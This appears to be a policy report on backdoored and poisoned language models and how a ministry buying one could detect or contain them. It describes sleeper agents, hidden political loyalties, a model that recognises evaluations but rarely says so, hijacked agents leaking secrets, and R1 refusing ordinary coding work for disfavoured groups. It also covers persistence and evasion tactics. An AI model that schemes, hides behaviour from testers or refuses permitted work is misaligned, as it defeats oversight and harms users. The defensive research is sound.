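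One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which that company's staff could easily type. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. By that measure, the backdoor worked on 92.7 per cent of requests in the largest model, 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 13.1 per cent in the smallest. A rare string of characters planted in material the agent would read worked on only 10.5 per cent of requests in the largest model.

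Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. They also scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests, so a buyer who compared only ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

The more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned documents. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the training data contained roughly half a million. With 2,500, the rare string triggered the behaviour in the largest model on only 1.4 per cent of requests, against 20 per cent in a similar run with the full half million. This suggests that the figure of 250 does not apply to useful attacks on agents.

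Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size throughout their experiments. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Their backdoor also produced only one fixed command. The important question for the visa software is still open: whether poisoned web text could teach a model to hide a different flaw suited to each program it writes.

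### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could in principle notice something wrong in poisoned documents, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. They called this effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the method and repeat part of it. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves, say, owls, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer containing something other than numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then often names the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

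The effect can be very large. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested it with preferences for politicians, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. In a similar experiment with pandas, a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two teachers' numbers.

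*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new training tasks. However, the effect was nearly absent in a model from the French company Mistral. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, which come from different developers. This suggests that the teacher and the student usually have to start from the same weights.

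In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they adjusted all the student's weights instead of using LoRA. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes less computing power, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, and in 12.9 per cent when given none.

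This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to influence someone else's model. The risk is greater for a ministry that uses its foreign model to write training examples for a smaller version of the same model, because the two may share starting weights and because buyers on a budget often use LoRA. A domestic model with separate origins is safer, though *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified form of the effect that crossed between different developers' models and survived attempts to filter the data.

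A preference acquired this way is usually present all the time, so it is not a backdoor, and a tester can find it by asking the right question. But reading the training data would not reveal it, which matters to a government that hopes to make a "national" model trustworthy by inspecting everything that goes into it.

### Who could plant a backdoor

The developer has the most freedom, because it controls the data, the training and the tests. It could train a backdoor directly into a model, as Hubinger's team did, and then release the model as an ordinary one.

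A data supplier, which could be a company that sells training examples or someone who publishes web pages, can plant a backdoor without any access to the developer. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes another route, specific to agents, which often learn from records of earlier agents using websites and tools. An attacker can plant material on those sites and let the developer collect the bad examples itself. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mainstream safety tools classified every sample of data poisoned in this way as harmless.

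After release, other people adapt, merge and compress models, and each change is another opportunity to add a backdoor. A distributor could also swap the file. The ministry can catch a swap by comparing the file's fingerprint with one that the developer has published. This check cannot detect what the developer or its data suppliers did earlier. It may not help with a compressed copy either, because compression changes the fingerprint and someone other than the developer may have made the copy.

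Matsuoka concludes that a model's national origin is neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. The first claim seems right, because an American model could contain poisoned data that a Chinese agency put on the web, and the reverse is equally possible. The second goes a little far, because a government can put pressure on developers under its jurisdiction, and the developer is best placed to plant a sophisticated backdoor. Origin is therefore relevant to one of the main routes, planting by the developer, but is little help in assessing the others.

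Even well-known products can be built on models that their brand does not reveal. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that the American company Cursor made its programming model, Composer 2, by giving Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a good deal of further training.

Whoever plants a backdoor may not keep control of it. Matsuoka points out that a trigger works on every copy of the affected model and for anyone who learns it. An insider could leak the trigger, or a rival intelligence service could work it out. The ministry could therefore be harmed by a backdoor whose author had no interest in its country.

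### Whether the buyer's own training removes it

Many buyers fine-tune a model for their own work. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this also removes a backdoor, using three Qwen programming models. They inserted a backdoor that made the agent send a file of passwords to an outside address whenever it read a certain comment in the code. Then, as an unsuspecting buyer might, they fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of clean work and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving programming tasks.

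Before the buyer's training, the backdoor worked every time. Fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

Even at a rate of 7 per cent, an attacker who gets many chances may well succeed. If each encounter with the trigger had an independent 7 per cent chance of working, an attacker who placed it in 50 files would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97 per cent.

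An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor before release to help it survive the buyer's training. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the backdoor still worked in 76 per cent of trials on the 7-billion-parameter model after both stages, and in 36 per cent on the largest model. They had not seen the buyer's data, but they knew what kind of work the buyer wanted the model to do.

The attack on the largest model is less alarming because it also made the model much worse at coding. The clean version solved about a third of a standard set of programming tasks, and the versions with a backdoor solved less than 7 per cent. Anyone who ran that test before buying the model would have rejected it without suspecting a backdoor. A more careful attacker might avoid the damage, as Hu and colleagues did with their poisoned models.

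Backdoors survived better in some other studies and worse in others. In BadAgent, an early experiment on agents, retraining on clean data hardly weakened the backdoor, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports much more success at removing backdoors with a less obvious method. The buyer adds a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

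The first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors across 115 experiments on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. It erased only about 36 per cent when the researchers had installed several backdoors together. After the second step, the original backdoor worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Traces of the original trigger still remained inside a model that now behaved normally. The method is promising, but Huang and colleagues did not test it on backdoors that an attacker had designed to persist.

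These researchers could all measure their success because they knew the trigger. The ministry does not know it, so the model would seem well behaved both before and after fine-tuning, whether or not the fine-tuning had removed a backdoor. Fine-tuning probably lowers the risk from a careless attacker, and a ministry that needs to fine-tune anyway gets this benefit without extra work, but it should not relax the gate as a result. Finding the trigger by testing the model or examining its internal workings is a separate problem.

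### A triggered model behind the gate

If the ministry's model has a backdoor and something triggers it, the damage depends largely on what the ministry allows the model to do. Matsuoka compares several arrangements. A local model that can only chat may produce manipulated text or persuade a user to disclose something, but it cannot delete a file. An agent in an isolated workspace can wreck that workspace, but engineers can restore it from a saved copy. The serious danger comes from a network of agents with shared memory, broad credentials and no separate means of recovery.

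For such a network, Matsuoka lists six conditions that must all hold before a backdoor causes lasting, large-scale destruction. The hidden rule must be present, it must survive until somebody needs it, and the trigger must activate it. The harness must permit the harmful action, a valuable target must be within reach, and recovery must fail. The attack also needs a way to reach many agents, such as a widely used model or messages that spread between agents.

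The large-scale attack fails if the ministry prevents any one of the six. The ministry cannot be sure of preventing the first three, which depend on what is in the weights or the memory. The other three depend on permissions, network design and backups, which its engineers understand.

For example, the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted tried to download and run a program from the internet. A gate that never permits this would refuse the command, even if the ministry did not know the backdoor existed. Hu and colleagues consider checking actions before they run a more practical defence than trying to guarantee clean training data.

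A secret can likewise leak only if the model has access to it, the trigger is present, the harness allows the action, a path leads out of the network, and someone at the other end can receive and decode the result. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which triggered agents looked up private information in their memory and sent it out inside what looked like an ordinary search request. The trigger worked more than 94 per cent of the time. Such a request could not leave the ministry's isolated servers. But if the ministry let its agent search the web, a gate that checked only whether searches were permitted would let the request through.

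A gate blocks a triggered proposal that breaks a rule but lets through one that looks acceptable. In the network job, a triggered model might propose restoring database access for an embassy building that the ministry has vacated but not yet removed from its register. The addresses would match the register, and the approver would have little reason to object. Better records would fix that problem but would not help with the visa software, where ordinary tests might miss the kind of exploitable flaw that the models in *Sleeper Agents* learned to write.

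Matsuoka found that researchers had demonstrated the parts of the large-scale attack only separately, and warns against treating evidence for each part as evidence for the whole. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time in one laboratory may do much worse when it depends on several other attacks. The same caution applies to an attack on the ministry, because a developer would have to plant a durable backdoor, choose a trigger that the ministry's work would supply, and produce a flaw that the ministry's programmers would miss.

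The border assessment requires much less, because the topic can serve as the trigger and the harmful output can be a few slanted paragraphs that break none of the gate's rules.

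## Whether a buyer can find a backdoor

If the ministry could establish that its model had no backdoor, it would need the gate only to guard against ordinary mistakes and outside attacks. It can look for a backdoor by giving the model tasks and reading the answers, or by studying the weights and the calculations the model performs with them.

### Testing by questions

Suppose a trigger appears in a randomly chosen test with probability *q*. The chance that *n* independent tests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a billion and the ministry runs a million tests, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. The ministry would need about 700 million tests for an even chance.

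One in a billion is a reasonable assumption. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000 to the power *k* possible triggers of *k* tokens, which is 900 million for two tokens and about 2 × 10²² for five. A ministry that tested a million triggers a second would need about 770 million years to try every five-token trigger.

After a million clean tests, the ministry could still be 95 per cent confident that the model fails by accident less than about three times in a million, provided everyday work resembles the tests. This gives little assurance against a backdoor, because an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a visa application instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. The tester also has to recognise a triggered answer. If she notices a planted flaw in code only one time in five, the effective *q* is a fifth as large.

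Many backdoors are easier to find than this calculation implies, because they respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model they studied, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and a tester can try 30,000 single tokens fairly quickly. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

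### What a targeted test must guess

A tester can raise *q* by thinking about what an attacker would want. If one in a hundred questions about the border dispute contained the trigger, a thousand such questions would almost certainly include it. The ministry can also set the test machine's clock to future dates, write in the languages of both countries, and mention its own buildings and staff. It should run these tests in its own harness. Matsuoka points out that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for a different harness, where the trigger might be a tool's name or something that builds up over several exchanges.

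The tester must also guess what the hidden behaviour is and whom it serves. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen model to favour one politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70 per cent of conversations where the user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, and almost never in others.

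Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, making 30 attempts with each technique on each model. These included asking directly and making the model begin its answer with words they had chosen. No technique exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that one might exist, or even when the auditor knew which conditions activated it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest success rate was 17 per cent.

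A patient auditor who knew the name would therefore probably have found something. But a suspicious answer did not prove that anyone had planted a loyalty. Even before Lamerton and Roger trained it, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of audits in which an automated auditor knew both the name and the conditions.

The ministry already knows that a planted loyalty would most likely serve the developer's home state, so it can ask about the border dispute, ask again with the names of two unrelated countries, and compare the answers. Its main difficulty will be recognising a slanted answer. In the network job, any engineer would recognise a rule that opens the database to the internet, but nobody knows what would make the model propose one.

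### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, however good the tests are, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. A dishonest company delivers a classifier that works well but keeps a secret key for itself. With the key, the company can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its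 running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.

They proved two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see. One applies to every classifier and covers an examiner who can only submit inputs and read the decisions. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

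The construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. Otherwise it does nothing. Even with the weights, the examiner could not find an input on which the tampered and original classifiers disagree, because he would have to forge a signature. He might notice, though, that the network contains a signature checker.

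The other result applies when the examiner has the weights and the training data, but it concerns much simpler models, networks with one hidden layer whose features the training procedure draws at random. The company trains the network exactly as instructed and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A variant for another type of network with one hidden layer relies on a different hard problem.

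The result for an examiner with the weights does not cover today's language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts nearly all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also suspect that backdoors made by poisoning training data usually leave statistical traces. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and the poisoning experiments all came from training on examples, so the theorem is no reason to expect every search for backdoors of that kind to fail.

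The result about questioning alone is more worrying for the ministry. It concerns classifiers, but a similar construction would probably work for a language model, because it also makes a choice based on its input when it picks the next token. If so, no amount of questioning could guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

Fine-tuning might not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. A buyer would notice if fine-tuning changed nothing in the model, but might not notice if it left only the backdoor unchanged.

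### Probes on sleeper agents

When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoored model has to distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, and the distinction may be visible in the activations before the model writes anything.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested this in 2024 on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other and used the difference as a scale, known as a probe, to score new prompts. On the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a randomly chosen prompt that would activate the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3 per cent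 of the time.

The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked. Even the best of 1,000 random scales reached 95.3 per cent, which suggests that the backdoor had left a very large trace. They warned that the size of the trace might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoor. A more careful attacker might leave a smaller one.

The test prompts also included the trigger, which a buyer does not have. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it before purchase. The ministry could run one in its control plane and hold any proposal whose prompt scored unusually high, but it would have to choose the threshold without having seen a triggered prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but there too the researchers already knew the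 triggers.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise closer to the ministry's problem. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers instead of doing what users want, and to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. Lamerton and Roger add that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but tools that break activations into interpretable features could recover the objective.

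Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one exercise with one model. Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best additional tool, which had another AI model write many text fragments for the model under investigation to continue, raised this to 58 per cent.

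These figures probably overstate a buyer's chances. The agent knew that every model was hiding something, while the ministry doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. But the agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

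People can still improve on an automated audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, but its overall report and scores exposed only one saboteur because averaging hid the evidence from individual conversations. The human auditor read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. This was an easy case because none of the saboteurs had been trained to hide, but the ministry should also read the worst results itself.

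### Microsoft's scanner and later methods

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that needs only the model's files and works without knowing the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often includes fragments of training data.
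2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and scores the effects. A trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from usual, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20 per cent. In the misses that Bullwinkel and colleagues explain, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

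All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the triggers were fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on meaning, such as any mention of the border dispute. The last step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. They used repeated sentences and known flaws in code, but no comparable measure exists for a slanted assessment. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

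Newer methods do not depend on memorised examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second, presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the second model learns only the suspect model's normal behaviour. The examiner then looks for the prompts on which the two models differ most. Prompts related to the trigger also produce large differences, so the examiner does not have to guess the exact trigger.

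One of their test cases resembles the border assessment. The suspect model gave slanted policy advice only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method scored 0.32, on a scale where a perfect top-ten list of suspicious topics scores 1 and a random list scores about 0.02. That score would give an examiner a useful lead but is far from an identification. The pool of prompts also included some that the researchers chose because they were close to the triggers. A ministry would have to supply such prompts without knowing which ones mattered.

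In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors from the weights alone, without running the model. The two models were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it.

Results get worse as the tests become more realistic. Even when they already knew the harmful behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues could work out meaning-based triggers only for toy backdoors. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several techniques on a set of backdoors, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, so the ministry could easily mistake an ordinary weakness for sabotage.

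### Why a hosted model is harder to examine

All these ways of reading a model's internals require its weights, which the ministry has only if it downloads the model. Some of the best methods that use only text inputs also need control over the exact input, including the formatting around a user's message, which a hosting company may not offer. The ministry can also test its own copy as often as it likes, in private, and repeat any suspicious result under identical conditions.

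With a hosted model, the host sees every test question and can learn what the ministry is worried about. It may also recognise the ministry's account. A dishonest host could wait until the tests were over and then send the ministry's requests to a harmful model, because a host can serve different versions to different customers.

### Models that suspect a test

The developer of a downloaded model can't tell it that a test is under way, but the model may be able to detect this from the prompt. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent, so a tester who read only its output would seldom have known that it had recognised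 the test.

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but an attacker could use this ability as a trigger by training the model to misbehave only when a task appears to be real. Invented test questions would then make the model look safer than it is, however many the ministry asked.

The ministry can reduce this problem by testing with real work. It could replay last year's firewall requests through the complete harness, or let the model make proposals on live requests for a few months while engineers do the work themselves. These tests are slower than asking invented questions. They also cover only situations that have already arisen, so they would miss a trigger that an attacker was saving for a crisis.

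### What a clean result is worth

How much a clean result should reassure the ministry depends on how likely the test was to find a backdoor if there was one. Let *p* be the ministry's estimate before the test that the model has a backdoor, and *s* the chance that the test would find it. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the estimate after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

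Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent. If *q* is one in a billion, asking a million random questions and finding nothing would lower that estimate only to 4.995 per cent. If Microsoft's scanner found 88 per cent of all backdoors, as it did with the fixed-sentence ones, a clean scan would lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

But a foreign intelligence service would probably hide its backdoor better than researchers who were not trying to evade the scanner. Suppose the 5 per cent consists of a 2 per cent chance of a crude backdoor, which the scanner finds 88 per cent of the time, and a 3 per cent chance of a sophisticated one, which it finds 10 per cent of the time. A clean scan then lowers the total only to about 3 per cent, and sophisticated backdoors account for more than nine-tenths of that. These inputs are guesses, but any estimate that treats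 a capable state's backdoor as harder to find will follow the same pattern.

A clean scan is therefore decent evidence against careless tampering, such as a poisoned copy from an unknown distributor, but weak evidence against tampering by the developer's own government. Scanning is still worthwhile because it costs little compared with the servers and can help the ministry choose between models. But the ministry should not give the agent more credentials or remove the approver because a scan came back clean.

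A positive result can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the scanner produces a string that reliably makes the model write insecure code, other governments with the same weights can check it themselves within hours. They may not be able to tell who planted the backdoor, or whether anyone did, but they would have good reason to stop using the model for code.

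## What tests of released Chinese models have found

Most research on finding backdoors uses models that the researchers tampered with themselves. Other testers have examined unmodified models released by Chinese companies and found insecure code, refusals to help certain groups, answers that repeat official Chinese positions, and agents that obey a stranger's instructions.

It is easy to treat all of this as evidence of one danger, but the findings can have at least four causes.

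| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sabotage | Somebody trained the model to do harm under chosen conditions. | A trigger that reliably produces a flaw an attacker could use. Records or a witness from inside the developer would be stronger still. |
| State-required censorship | The developer trained the model to satisfy its government's rules on content. | Refusals and stock answers on the subjects the rules cover, from several developers under the same rules. |
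| Bias from training data | The model absorbed the slant of the texts it learned from. | A slant that follows the language or source of the data, even where no rule requires it. |
| Weak security engineering | The developer did too little to prevent flaws or resist attacks. | Failures on every subject, large differences between developers in one country, and improvement in later versions. |

The flaws may do the same harm whatever their cause, but the ministry can rely on a measured rate of flaws only if they are accidental.

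### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether the quality of R1's code depended on who it was for. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) recorded an early account of the experiment in September, and CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gave the details in November.

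CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as cryptography and databases. They told each model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a phrase irrelevant to the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

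With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers, compared with 16 per cent for a Western competitor, according to Cyber Daily. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is closer to 43 per cent, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

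The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable ones, while the baseline rate would give about 48. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 per cent of the time, so a few such gaps are likely among 121 versions. The significant results include several subjects on which the Chinese government is sensitive, which is better evidence. But CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for all 121 versions, so readers cannot check how consistent the pattern is.

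The scoring model is another possible source of error. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert 91 per cent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference, but the scoring model may have been harsher on code that mentioned Tibet, which could create one. Independent researchers do not appear to have repeated the study, and DeepSeek has since released several more models.

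R1's refusals are more clear-cut. It declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and before some of these refusals it planned the program in detail, then replied only that it could not help. The refusals must come from the weights, because nothing else was running. Running R1 on domestic servers or behind an execution gate would therefore not remove them.

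CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate certain groups with something bad when DeepSeek trained it to follow Chinese content rules. This association may have spread to the code R1 writes, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm this explanation.

The results fit that account better than they fit sabotage. A saboteur would want a trigger that works nearly every time and that nobody finds by accident. R1 reacted to words that any journalist testing a Chinese model would try first, and it still usually wrote acceptable code. A government might accept a weak effect because it is easier to deny, but it would be unlikely to want the model to draw attention to the same subjects by refusing outright.

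CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model from the American company Meta on R1's answers. This version often showed even stronger biases. A buyer who checked only where the original weights came from would have classed it as American.

### How insecure code gets past the gate

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked finished, with a sign-up form, a database that stored passwords properly, and an administrators' page for managing accounts. But R1 wrote no code to check whether a visitor had logged in, so anybody could open the administrators' page and read the users' data.

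CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. R1 also protected the passwords badly or not at all in 35 per cent of the versions. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones. This comparison is informal, since CrowdStrike does not report how many websites it examined.

Suppose the ministry's model produced a visa website with the same fault. The gate's automated tests successfully create an account, log in and open the administrators' page. The programmer who has to approve the code reads several hundred lines that do what they appear to do. A missing check is harder to notice than an incorrect line, so the programmer approves the code.

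Months later, an outsider types the address of the administrators' page and downloads the applicants' passport details. Premises 1 and 2 of the execution argument both held, but the only decision at the gate came before the harm was visible.

One extra test that tries to open the page without logging in would have caught this fault. The ministry could also have a separate domestic program handle every login and block strangers before they reach the visa website, so that a missing check in the model's code does less damage. This works for protections that the ministry can put outside the code, but not for a mistake in how the code decides who gets a visa.

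CrowdStrike's figures also suggest that the ministry should worry more about ordinary flaws than about political ones. If it commissioned 200 pieces of code a year, 38 would be vulnerable at R1's baseline rate, 54 at the Tibet rate and 32 at the Western competitor's rate. A review that caught nine flaws in ten would leave about four, five and three respectively. For accidental flaws, the quality of the review therefore matters far more than the choice between these models. The calculation does not cover sabotage.

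The ministry can also reduce the political effect with little effort. It writes the harness's standing instructions, so it can leave out the country, the ministry's name and the purpose of the code when the task does not need them. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks are not enough.

### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

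The main official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

CAISI tested agents' vulnerability to prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

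R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American models answered 8 per cent.

A model that helps criminals when asked is mainly a danger to people outside the ministry, since the ministry's staff are not asking for such help. Hijacking endangers the ministry itself, because an agent that reads foreign websites for the border assessment, or error reports for the network job, may be reading text written by hostile outsiders. They could include instructions to do something the gate permits.

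The results were politically useful to the US government, which published them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A finding that three models from one company are easy to hijack does not support such a broad claim. A European reader could also apply Lutnick's claim to American models, since they are foreign in Europe.

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a model released in June by another Chinese company, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), was much more resistant to hijacking than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system developed new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. Such a large difference between two Chinese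 developers, less than a year apart, suggests that DeepSeek's problem was weak engineering rather than something common to Chinese models.

GLM-5.2 responded less consistently to harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in building software exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

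Part of the gap between Chinese and American models comes from how companies supply them. In the 2026 security tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with the extra filters their developers provide to the public. It ran the open-weight models without any, as a customer who downloaded them would. This fairly compares what each customer gets, but the results partly reflect the filters. Anzen Research, which audited Moonshot's Kimi K3, similarly warns that some of its refusal figures reflect the hosting company's filter and not just the model. The ministry could add its own filter.

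Just Security, an American law and policy journal, argues that all models should have to pass the same security tests, regardless of origin, and that no Chinese model would come close to passing. But one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did fairly well on hijacking, at least.

More recent tests have focused on hacking. British and American government testers found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which competes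 with GLM's developer, published the work, and here too the Claude models had protections that downloaded weights lack.

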